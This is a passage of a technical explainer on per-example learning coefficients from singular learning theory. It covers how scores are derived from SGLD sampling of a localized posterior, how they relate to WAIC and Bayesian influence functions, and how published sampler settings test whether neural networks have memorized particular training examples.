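# Per-example learning coefficients as a test for memorized and structured knowledge in neural networks

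## Background: low-loss volume, learning coefficients and memorization

A per-example learning coefficient measures how much a trained neural network's error on a single input grows when the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are changed in ways that keep the error over the whole dataset low. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters are partly redundant. Researchers have tried using the coefficient to find inputs that a network has memorized. Memorization can expose private or copyrighted training data, and networks that have memorized wrong labels tend to do worse on new inputs.

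### Losses and their derivatives

A network has d parameters, collected in a vector w, and is trained on n examples, each an input xᵢ with its recorded output yᵢ. For any input, the network assigns a probability to every possible output. The per-example loss ℓᵢ(w) is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to yᵢ given xᵢ, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training loss is the average, Lₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w). Training adjusts w to reduce Lₙ until progress stops, and w₀ denotes the resulting trained parameters.

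The gradient of a loss is the vector of its first derivatives with respect to the d parameters. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the gradients for individual examples can be nonzero as long as they sum to zero. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. A small step δ from a minimum raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, so the loss rises steeply along eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues and is flat, to second order, along those with eigenvalue zero.

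The Fisher information F is a similar matrix for the network's predictions. It is computed by taking the outer product of the gradient of each possible output's log-probability with itself, then averaging over examples and outputs, with each output weighted by the network's own probability for it. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that ½δᵀFδ is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predictions before and after the step δ. Computing F requires no labels. F equals the Hessian of the expected loss when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the outputs, but can differ from it otherwise.

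### Volume near a trained solution

Suppose that any rise in loss smaller than a tolerance ε is acceptable. The acceptable parameter settings near w₀ fill a region of some volume V(ε), which shrinks as the tolerance does. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure the complexity of a trained network by how fast it shrinks. For small ε the volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

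and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. In some cases a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side, without affecting λ. Strictly, the loss in this definition is the population loss, the average over everything the data source could produce, and w₀ is a local minimum of it. The coefficient also has a reading in bits: each time the tolerance halves, it takes about λ more bits to specify a setting that still qualifies.

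In a model with one parameter w, a loss of w² stays below ε for w between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. In general, a loss of w²ᵏ gives λ = 1/(2k), so flatter minima have lower coefficients. For example, when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for w² shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, while the interval for w⁴ shrinks only from about 0.63 to 0.2.

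Multiplying a loss by 100 does not change its exponent. The interval for 100w² is ten times shorter than the one for w², but its length is still proportional to √ε. Ordinary sharpness affects the constant c but not the learning coefficient. This is easy to forget because people often describe a high coefficient as a need for "precise" parameters.

The loss (u+v)² has two parameters, but they are redundant because only their sum affects the loss. Substituting s = u+v gives the loss s², which does not depend on v. Inside a small disc around the origin, the acceptable settings form a strip along the line u = −v, with a width proportional to √ε and a length that hardly depends on ε. The strip's area therefore scales as √ε, so λ = 1/2 even though there are two parameters. The substitution does not affect λ because, as Lau and colleagues prove, a smooth and invertible change of variables stretches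 volumes only by bounded factors and so cannot change the exponent.

If the loss instead curves upward in all d directions, the acceptable region is an ellipsoid with every axis proportional to √ε. Its volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, half the parameter count. The coefficient is therefore the same at every such minimum.

### Singular models and the limits of the Hessian

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive definite everywhere, meaning that every small step changes the predictions to second order. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks fail both conditions. Exchanging two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameter vector but not the function. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without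 changing the function.

The smallest two-layer network, which has two parameters a and b and outputs abx, behaves this way. Assume the inputs are scaled so that x² averages 1. If the correct output is x, the average squared error is (ab−1)². Near a = b = 1, substituting a = 1+u and b = 1+v gives (u+v+uv)², which a change of variables reduces to the strip above, with λ = 1/2. If the correct output is always 0, the error is a²b². At the origin, every second derivative of a²b² is zero, but the loss still rises when both parameters move away from zero.

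For a regular model, the learning coefficient is half the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian. The table shows the results of trying this rule on the small examples and a few others.

| Loss | Parameters | V(ε) shrinks like | LLC | Half the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| u² + v² | 2 | ε | 1 | 1 |
| (u+v)² | 2 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
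| u⁴ + v⁴ | 2 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 0 |
| u²v⁴ | 2 | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| a²b² | 2 | ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 0 |

The rule holds for (u+v)² because the loss is constant along the flat direction. It fails when the loss is flat to second order but rises at a higher order. The last three losses all have a zero Hessian at the origin, but their coefficients are not all the same.

This kind of failure could occur in many directions in a trained network. Bernstein and colleagues cite several studies of Hessian spectra that found a few directions with high curvature and many with eigenvalues near zero. Older measures of flatness use the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is minus infinity if even one eigenvalue is zero, and Lau and colleagues call that quantity ill-defined for neural networks. But eigenvalues near zero still give some curvature, so the examples above cannot settle whether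 higher-order terms matter at the perturbation sizes used in practice. That requires experiments.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw random parameter settings near w₀ and look at how much the loss rises. The draws come from the localized posterior, a probability distribution with density proportional to

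exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖² ).

The first term favors settings with low training loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. The second term pulls the draws back toward the trained parameters, with localization strength γ. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of Lₙ(w) over the draws − Lₙ(w₀) ).

In practice the draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes ordinary minibatch gradient steps with added Gaussian noise.

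The one-parameter case makes it plausible that an average rise in loss recovers a volume exponent. If the loss is w² and γ is zero, the density is proportional to exp(−nβw²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss over the draws is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w²ᵏ the same calculation gives 1/(2k). A larger β keeps the draws closer to the minimum and makes the rise in loss smaller, but the factor nβ cancels this effect. When γ is positive, the result for w² becomes nβ/(2nβ+γ), which is below 1/2, so a strong pull biases the estimate downward.

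Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because of an expansion of the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight near w₀. For large n, the free energy is approximately nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n. At β = 1/log n, the average of nLₙ(w) over the draws has the same two leading terms, so subtracting nLₙ(w₀) and dividing by log n gives the estimator. The mathematics covers a hard boundary around w₀. They assume, but have not proved, that the soft Gaussian pull gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

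They tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearities. The exact learning coefficients of these networks are known, and the estimates tracked them in networks of up to 100 million parameters. No true value is available for an ordinary image classifier, and they recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a setting and differ in one factor.

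The same expansion links the coefficient to generalization in Bayesian theory. When two solutions have equal training loss, the posterior puts more weight near the one with the lower λ. Watanabe also showed that a Bayesian learner's expected excess error on new data is λ/n to leading order. But ordinary training is not Bayesian sampling, and Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the connection holds outside the Bayesian setting. They did find the expected pattern in image classifiers, where higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy.

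### What counts as memorization

For testing purposes, a memorized example is one the model gets right only because that example was in its training data. Researchers have measured this in three ways, which do not always give the same result.

The simplest method is to plant examples that no network could get right by learning a rule. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones, and standard networks still fitted them perfectly with the usual training settings. The networks had no rule to learn, and their error rate on new images approached 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes. Later experiments usually corrupt a small share of the labels, so that the same network trains on both ordinary examples and ones it can only memorize. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of their training images a label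 drawn from the nine wrong classes. This method is attractive because the experimenter knows which examples to look for, but planting a label does not guarantee that the network learns it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues trained an image model with 10% random labels, and it reproduced about 82% of those labels.

The counterfactual approach asks what would have happened without the example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the score

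mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on example i, trained without i],

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. A label counts as memorized when the difference exceeds some fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Measuring this directly means retraining many times for every example, which comes to millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way around that. They trained thousands of models (2,000 for the image collection ImageNet), each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the models that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or higher.

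Those high scorers were a mixture of mislabeled images, outliers and valid but unusual images. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. Feldman had predicted something like this, because if a dataset has only one photograph of a rare kind of bird, the network has to memorize its label to do well on other birds of that kind, and one photograph isn't enough to distinguish a rare kind from a mistake. So a memorized example need not be a bad one. The memorization score describes a training procedure, averaged over many runs, whereas a learning coefficient describes one trained network, so an example could have a high score even if this particular network handles it by a general rule.

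The usual evidence that a language model has memorized a text is that it can continue the text verbatim. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable if the model produces it exactly when given the k tokens (words or pieces of words) that precede it in the training data. The model must always choose the most likely next token. The paper's standard test asks for 50 tokens, about 25 words. The result depends heavily on the length of the prompt. The largest model tested continued 33% of the test sequences correctly after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, on a test set that deliberately over-represents repeated text.

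Exact reproduction can also happen without memorization, since a capable model can complete a number sequence or a stock phrase that was not in its training data. Carlini and colleagues ran their test on a comparable model with different training data, and it completed about 6% of the sequences, against 40% for the model trained on them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a text as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives to nearly all similar texts from outside the training data. This correction is large for short passages. The language model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages roughly 24% as often as endings from its training data.

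The definitions can give very different results for repeated text. If a license notice occurs a thousand times in the training data, deleting one copy has almost no effect, so its counterfactual score is near zero, yet the model may recite it word for word. A planted random label should have a high counterfactual score, because nothing else in the data predicts it. A test may therefore work on random labels but fail on recited text, so results in the two settings should be judged separately.

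### The fragility hypothesis

The hypothesis under test is that memorized behavior needs precise parameters and should therefore break first when the parameters change. The online essay *Interpreting Complexity* calls memorization "the most fragile and least efficient form of computation" and predicts the highest per-example scores for memorized inputs. Merullo and colleagues similarly suggest that if a network has stored one exact data point, disturbing the weights used to recognize it should make the loss on that point rise sharply.

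This might be so for two reasons. One is that the stored item is delicate, so its own loss climbs steeply when the relevant parameters move. The other is that the average loss depends so weakly on those parameters that they can move far. Suppose n−1 examples all depend on a parameter u, each with loss u², while a single example depends on its own parameter v, with loss v². Every example is equally delicate with respect to its own parameter. But the average loss is ((n−1)u² + v²)/n, so under the localized posterior, ignoring the pull, v wanders √(n−1) times as far as u, or a hundred times as far with 10,001 examples. The single example breaks first because it contributes so little to the average loss.

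Real networks presumably mix the two, but they have different implications for what a high score means. If a high score comes mostly from isolation, it shows that few other examples rely on the same parameters. That would be true of a memorized label and also of a rare skill that the network learned properly.

The mathematics also does not guarantee that memorizing has the higher learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter, w⁸f₁(x) + (1−w⁸)f₂(x), in which f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model is the lookup table, the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and the coefficient is 1/16. Near w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, the error grows quadratically and the coefficient is 1/2, so the lookup table is the more robust solution. They regard the example as contrived because a real network's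 parameters do not just blend two ready-made functions, and that seems right. Still, the example shows that any link between memorization and fragility is a property of particular networks, which only experiments can establish.

Even if all memorized knowledge is brittle, some brittle knowledge may not be memorized. When Merullo and colleagues removed the weight components with the least curvature from a language model, it lost most of its ability to recite training text, but it also became much worse at arithmetic. They could not tell whether the model had memorized the answers or was calculating them with narrowly specialized mechanisms.

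## Defining a score for one example

The estimator λ̂ gives one number for a trained network and its whole dataset, but testing the fragility hypothesis requires a number for each example. Because the training loss is an average over examples, the estimator can be split into one number per example.

### The mean score

Substituting Lₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w) into the formula for λ̂ cancels the factor n and leaves a sum over examples:

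λ̂ = Σᵢ β · ( average of ℓᵢ(w) over the draws − ℓᵢ(w₀) ).

The mean score of example i is its own term in this sum:

mᵢ = β · ( average of ℓᵢ(w) over the draws − ℓᵢ(w₀) ).

For any set of draws, even a small or unrepresentative one, the mean scores add up exactly to the λ̂ computed from those draws. Their average is therefore λ̂/n, which is usually tiny. For example, if a network trained on 60,000 images has an estimated coefficient of 300, the average mean score is 0.005. At β = 1/log n, about 0.09 here, that corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.055 per image. An image whose loss rose by 2 would have a mean score of about 0.18, or 36 times the average.

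The 2025 essay *Interpreting Complexity* introduced this quantity as the "per-sample LLC", but on a different scale. It multiplies the average rise in an example's loss by n instead of β. At β = 1/log n, its values are n log n times as large as the mean scores here, and they no longer add up to λ̂. The factor is the same for every example, so the ranking within one run does not change, but a numerical threshold from one convention does not apply in the other.

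The isolated-parameter example from the background section shows how the mean score divides the coefficient among examples. In that case, n−1 examples have loss u² and one has loss v². Without the pull, u² averages 1/(2β(n−1)) over the localized posterior and v² averages 1/(2β). Each of the n−1 examples therefore has mean score 1/(2(n−1)), and the other example has mean score 1/2. These scores add up to 1, the correct coefficient for a loss that curves upward in two directions. Each parameter contributes 1/2, which is divided equally among the examples that depend on it.

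### The loss trace and the variance score

The loss trace of example i is the list of its loss changes, ℓᵢ(w) − ℓᵢ(w₀), one for each draw w. The mean score is β times the average of this list, and very different lists can have the same average. One example's loss might rise by 1 in every draw, while another's rises by 100 in one draw out of a hundred and otherwise stays put. The variance score tells them apart:

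vᵢ = variance of ℓᵢ(w) over the draws.

The variance score is 0 for the steady example and 99 for the other. Subtracting the constant ℓᵢ(w₀) does not change the variance, so the score needs no baseline at the trained parameters. It also cannot be negative.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, computed the covariance between the losses of every pair of inputs, and vᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the resulting matrix. They wanted to find inputs that a network processes in similar ways, so for most of their analysis they converted the covariances to correlations. This divides out the variances, which are the quantities used here to score single examples.

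Different examples can stand out under the two scores. Suppose a model has one parameter w, which estimates the average of n measurements yᵢ, and each measurement has loss ½(yᵢ − w)². Training sets w₀ to the average of the data. Moving w by δ changes the loss of measurement i by −rᵢδ + ½δ², where rᵢ = yᵢ − w₀ is its residual. Without the pull, δ has mean zero and variance 1/(nβ) under the localized posterior. The term −rᵢδ averages to zero, so every measurement has the same mean score, 1/(2n), even if it is an outlier. The variance score is rᵢ²/(nβ) + 1/(2n²β²), which grows with the square of the residual. The table gives values for β = 1.

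| Example | Mean score | Variance score |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10,000 measurements, with residual 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| One of 10,000 measurements, with residual 10 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| One of 10,000 examples that depend on u | 0.00005 | 0.000000005 |
| The only example that depends on v | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Isolation raises both scores. A large residual raises only the variance score here, because all the measurements have the same second derivative and differ only in their gradients. In a real network, gradients and second derivatives usually both vary, so the contrast should be less clear.

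### The singular fluctuation

The sum of the variance scores estimates a second quantity from singular learning theory. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, calls the sum V = Σᵢ vᵢ the functional variance. He defines the singular fluctuation as

ν = limit of (β/2) · E[V] as n grows,

where the expectation runs over possible training sets. As Adam and colleagues point out, adding up the diagonal of the loss kernel over the training set therefore estimates ν, up to the constant β/2.

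In the measurement example, if the noise has variance 1, the variance scores add up to about 1/β, which gives ν = 1/2, the same value as the learning coefficient λ. Watanabe shows that both equal d/2 whenever a model is regular and can represent the data source exactly. In singular models they can differ. At β = 1, a Bayesian learner's expected excess error is about λ/n on new data and (λ − 2ν)/n on its training data, so the training error understates the error on new data by about 2ν/n on average.

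Two things complicate the estimate of ν. First, unlike λ, ν depends on β. Draws made at β = 1/log n, the usual setting for λ̂, give the fluctuation at that temperature, which may not be the one in the formulas for ordinary Bayesian learning. Second, the limit is for an average over training sets. For a single training set, Watanabe proves only that V converges in distribution, so in a singular model V may keep varying from one dataset to the next however large n becomes.

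### How an example's loss responds to its own weight

The variance score has a more direct connection to memorization. Give each example its own coefficient bₖ, so that the density of the localized posterior is proportional to e^(−S), with

S(w) = Σₖ bₖ ℓₖ(w) + (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖².

Setting every bₖ to β recovers the usual localized posterior. The expected loss of example i is then A/Z, where A = ∫ ℓᵢ e^(−S) dw and Z = ∫ e^(−S) dw. The coefficient bᵢ appears only in the term bᵢℓᵢ, so differentiating with respect to it multiplies each integrand by −ℓᵢ. This gives dA/dbᵢ = −∫ ℓᵢ² e^(−S) dw and dZ/dbᵢ = −∫ ℓᵢ e^(−S) dw. By the quotient rule,

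dE[ℓᵢ]/dbᵢ = −E[ℓᵢ²] + (E[ℓᵢ])² = −vᵢ.

The expected loss of an example with a high variance score falls quickly when the example gets more weight and rises quickly when it gets less. The identity is exact for any model where the integrals are well-behaved.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use a more general version, in which any other quantity, such as the loss on a test input, can replace ℓᵢ in the expectation. The derivative is then minus that quantity's covariance with ℓᵢ, which they call the Bayesian influence function. Classical influence functions instead track how the minimum of the loss moves as the weight changes. This requires inverting the Hessian, which is impossible when some eigenvalues are zero. For regular models, Kreer and colleagues show that the classical formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one.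 With the Gaussian pull included, the leading term is the dampened version that practitioners already use, which adds a constant, here γ, to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible.

Leaving example i out of the training data means lowering bᵢ from β to 0. Integrating the identity over that range gives

E[ℓᵢ] without example i − E[ℓᵢ] with example i = ∫₀^β vᵢ(b) db,

where vᵢ(b) is the variance score at weight b. If the variance stays roughly constant over the range, the right-hand side is about βvᵢ. The left-hand side resembles Feldman's memorization score, with expected loss in place of accuracy. A high variance score is thus a first-order prediction that the network would do badly on the example if it had never seen it.

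The first-order prediction is least accurate for the most isolated examples. For the single example with loss v², with β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the variance score is 0.45, so the predicted rise in its expected loss is also 0.45. Its expected loss actually rises from 0.48 to 10, because only the weak pull constrains v once the example is removed. The score still ranks this example far above the others, but it understates the effect of removal by a factor of about 20.

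The integral also describes a different experiment from Feldman's. After the example is removed, the draws stay near w₀, which training found with the example included. A network trained from scratch without the example might end up far from w₀.

To test their influence estimates, Kreer and colleagues retrained small image classifiers on random subsets of the CIFAR-10 image collection, rather than leaving out one example at a time. They correlated the resulting losses on query images with the losses that the estimates predicted. The Bayesian estimates did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions. In a similar test on a small language model they did worse than EK-FAC, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of sampling. These results are encouraging for the variance score but indirect, because they concern the effect of training examples on query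 examples, not the effect of an example on itself, which is what the variance score measures.

### Earlier uses in Bayesian statistics

Bayesian statisticians were computing variance scores long before anyone applied them to memorization in neural networks. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates a model's loss on new data by adding a penalty to its training loss:

WAIC = −(1/n) Σᵢ log( average of p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) over the draws ) + (β/n) Σᵢ vᵢ.

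The penalty for example i is βvᵢ, the same first-order correction for having trained on that example. Watanabe proves that for large n, WAIC agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each example on a posterior that excludes it. The result covers many singular models as well as regular ones. According to *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013), in a normal linear model with plenty of data, known noise and a uniform prior, the variances at β = 1 add up to approximately the number of parameters. Each vᵢ can then be read as example i's share of that number.

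Reweighting the existing posterior draws can also approximate leave-one-out cross-validation without the first-order step. Weighting each draw by e^(βℓᵢ(w)) cancels example i's contribution to the posterior, so the weighted average approximates an average over a posterior that excludes the example. The largest weights go to the draws that predict the example worst, so a few draws can dominate the average if removing the example would change the posterior a lot.

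Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, developed warning signs for this problem at β = 1. For each example, they fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 20% of the weights. Its shape parameter k describes how heavy the tail is, and when k is above 0.5 the weights have infinite variance. They found that the estimates still work well in practice for k up to about 0.7. Above that, they recommend sampling again without the example, using cross-validation with larger held-out groups, or choosing a model that is more tolerant of outliers. For WAIC, they suggest a simpler check, treating the result as unreliable if any vᵢ exceeds 0.4.

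The 0.4 threshold comes from simulations rather than a theorem, including one based on a study of test coaching in eight schools. In that simulation, Vehtari and colleagues multiplied the measured effects by larger and larger factors while keeping the measurement errors fixed, which made each school's result less useful for predicting the others. WAIC began to fail when one of the variances passed 0.4. The isolated example with loss v² would trigger both warnings, since its variance score is 0.45 and the tail of its weights has a k of about 0.95.

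Another of their datasets has 21 daily records from a plant that turns ammonia into nitric acid. The weights for the last record have infinite variance under a model with normally distributed errors. When Vehtari and colleagues switched to a Student-t distribution, which allows for occasional large errors, both k and the estimation error for that record fell. Only the model had changed, so an extreme k reflects how well a particular model fits an observation. An influential observation may be a recording error or a correct measurement that the model handles badly.

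These thresholds do not transfer directly to neural networks because Vehtari and colleagues calibrated them for full posteriors at β = 1. At β = 1/log n the draws spread more widely, so the same example would typically have a larger variance. A warning also means that one observation has too much influence for the approximation to work, but high influence may not amount to memorization.

The mean score also resembles the penalty in the deviance information criterion (DIC), which is based on the average loss over the posterior minus the loss at the average parameters. At β = 1, that penalty is twice the sum of the mean scores, except that the average parameters replace w₀ as the baseline. Watanabe shows that this baseline causes problems in singular models, where the best parameters can form a curved set and their average usually lies outside it. Using the trained parameters avoids this problem.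 But Vehtari and colleagues note that DIC can give a negative number of effective parameters, and the mean score can also be negative because its baseline is fixed.

### What a single score does not inherit from the theory

The mean scores add up to an estimate of a volume exponent, but each one does not estimate the volume exponent of that example's own loss. For instance, the losses u² and v² both have exponent 1/2, yet with 10,000 examples depending on u, their mean scores are 0.00005 and 0.5. The draws come from a distribution that favors low loss on the whole dataset, whereas estimating the exponent of ℓᵢ alone would require one that favors low values of ℓᵢ. In many cases w₀ is not even a minimum of ℓᵢ, so the exponent would not be defined there.

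The score therefore depends on all the other data. If m identical examples depend on v, each has mean score 1/(2m). Each copy of a license notice that occurs a thousand times would get a thousandth of the score of a notice that occurs once, even if the network recites it equally well in both cases. Changing the dataset used for sampling can change an example's score without any change to the network.

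A mean score can also be negative, even when the sampling works correctly. Suppose that near w = 0 one example has loss 2w² and another has loss 1 − w². The total is 1 + w², so w = 0 is a minimum for the two together, even though moving away from it lowers the second loss. If β is large enough to keep the draws near 0, the mean scores are 1 and −1/2, which sum to the correct coefficient of 1/2. When λ̂ itself is negative, however, Lau and colleagues suspect either that w₀ is not near a minimum or that the sampler has moved to a region of lower loss.

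The limit theorems are of little use for individual scores. For the whole dataset, Lau and colleagues derive an expansion in which the random error of λ̂ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n). Going from 10,000 examples to 100 million therefore reduces the error by about 30%, while the mean score, λ̂/n, shrinks by a factor of about 10,000 if λ̂ stays the same. The theorem would also hold if the total were divided among the examples in some other way, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular division is meaningful. The same is true of the limit theorem for the singular fluctuation, which concerns only the sum of the variances.

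There is also no proof that the scores stay the same under a change of coordinates. The learning coefficient does, but Lau and colleagues stress that their proof depends on taking the tolerance ε to zero, and that the volume at any fixed tolerance can change. Per-example scores are computed at a fixed β, γ and n, so the proof does not cover them. For example, if a hidden unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But the Gaussian pull penalizes distance in the new coordinates, so the draws cover different functions and the scores can change. Adam and colleagues hope that a version of the loss kernel defined for unlimited data would not depend on the coordinates, but they leave its definition to future work.

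## Drawing perturbed parameters and recording the losses

Both scores summarize how one example's loss varies over draws from the localized posterior. Computing them requires a sampler to produce the draws and a forward pass (running the network on an input without updating it) for every example at every draw. The same draws are used for every example, so the sampler only needs to run once.

### The procedure

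The steps below follow Adam et al. and Kreer et al. They use N scored examples and C chains, where each chain is an independent run of the sampler.

1. Run the trained network on all N examples and record each loss ℓᵢ(w₀).
2. Start C chains at w₀, each with its own random numbers.
3. In each chain, take b SGLD steps and discard them. This is the burn-in, which gives the chain time to spread out from w₀.
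4. Take T more steps in each chain. After each step, run the network on all N examples and store the N losses as one row of a matrix.
5. Stack the rows from all the chains. The loss matrix has CT rows, one per draw, and N columns, one per example.
6. Subtract ℓᵢ(w₀) from column i to get the loss trace of example i, then compute its mean score and its variance score, with CT − 1 as the divisor in the variance.

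Two mistakes are easy to make in the last step. One is comparing two examples' traces from different draws, which makes the comparison meaningless. The other is averaging the losses across chains before taking the variance, which shrinks the variance score, by a factor of C if the C chains are independent.

### The update rule

One SGLD step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/2) · [ (nβ/m) Σₖ ∇ℓₖ(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w₀) ] + √η · ξₜ,

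where η is the step size, the sum runs over a random minibatch of m training examples, and ξₜ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The bracket estimates the gradient of the log density of the localized posterior, with the sign reversed. Its first term is a minibatch estimate of nβ∇Lₙ, and its second is the pull toward w₀. The noise keeps the parameters from settling at the minimum.

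*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) derives the rule from Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion whose long-run distribution is the desired density. SGLD replaces the continuous motion with finite steps and the exact gradient with a minibatch estimate, and both replacements introduce errors.

A single direction shows how the step size matters. Suppose the average loss is ½hx² at displacement x from w₀, and ignore minibatch noise. Each step then multiplies x by 1 − ηa/2 and adds noise of variance η, where a = nβh + γ. The variance that such a step leaves unchanged is

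1 / ( a(1 − ηa/4) ).

The correct variance under the localized posterior is 1/a. The chain's variance is close to this when ηa is far below 4, but it grows without limit as ηa approaches 4. The starting point influences the chain for about 2/(ηa) steps, so a smaller η makes sampling more accurate but slower. The steepest direction limits how large η can be, and the flattest direction, where a equals γ, determines how long the chain has to run.

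### Preconditioning for language models

When steepness differs greatly between directions, no single step size suits them all, so preconditioned SGLD gives each parameter its own. The sampler keeps a running average vⱼ of the squared gradient for parameter j, divides η by √vⱼ plus a small constant that prevents division by zero, and rescales the noise to match. The correct variance 1/a does not depend on the step size, so for fixed vⱼ this changes the speed of exploration but not the target distribution. Because vⱼ changes as the parameters move, an exact version needs an additional correction term.

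Hitchcock and Hoogland compared how well five sampling algorithms recovered the known learning coefficients of deep linear networks. The algorithm with this form of preconditioning, which uses the running average from the training algorithm RMSProp, did best. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied it to Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated coefficients for whole models, not for single examples. They used four chains with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and minibatches of 32 sequences. The step size ranged from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest.

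### Published settings

The inverse temperature β, the localization strength γ and the sampler's dataset define the distribution, so changing them changes what the scores measure. The step size, minibatch size, burn-in and numbers of chains and draws only affect how well the draws represent that distribution. Longer runs can make the draws more representative, but they can't make up for a poor choice of β or γ. Kreer and colleagues say that nobody yet rigorously understands how to choose them.

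Adam and colleagues published settings for a two-layer transformer that does addition and division modulo 97, and for Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They also sampled Inception-v1 after training it with 1,000 wrong labels. The last three rows of the table follow from the other rows.

| Setting | Arithmetic transformer | Inception-v1 | Inception-v1 with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
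| Minibatch size m | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| Chains C | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Burn-in steps b | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Draws per chain T | 800 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Step size η | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| nβ | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| γ | 30,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total draws CT | 24,000 | 7,500 | 8,000 |
| Steps to forget the start in a flat direction, 2/(ηγ) | 333 | 10 | 50 |
| Curvature at which loss and pull are equally strong, γ/(nβ) | 60 | 200 | 200 |

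(For the transformer, the paper's text gives 30,000 draws after burn-in, which matches the settings only if the burn-in steps count as draws.)

For Inception-v1, the burn-in of 100 steps is ten times the forgetting time. For the transformer, the burn-in is shorter than the forgetting time, and the variance in a flat direction has reached only about 70% of its final value when the burn-in ends. Over the retained draws, the variance averages about 94% of its final value, so the mean scores should be only slightly too low. *Interpreting Complexity* recorded its traces from the first step, so they include the chain's initial drift away from w₀.

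The forgetting time also affects how many chains to run. Each transformer chain retains 800 draws, but they span only 2.4 forgetting times in a flat direction, so neighboring draws are nearly identical in that direction. Most of the independent information about flat directions comes from running 30 chains. Multiple chains can also run in parallel, and disagreement between them can reveal a problem. Since the variance score pools all the chains, chains that settle at different loss levels raise it even if the loss hardly varies within each one.

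Minibatches also add unwanted noise. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² along some direction, the variance of this noise per step is η(nβ)²σ²/(4m) times that of the intended noise. This ratio is about 0.00002σ² for the transformer and for the main Inception-v1 run. Doubling the minibatch size would halve the ratio but double the computation per step.

The localization strength γ controls how far the draws can move from the trained network in directions where the loss is flat. In these directions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√γ, or about 0.016 for Inception-v1. Results depend on the choice of γ. A small value lets the draws move far from the trained network, while a large one can hide differences in the loss.

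### What temperature does

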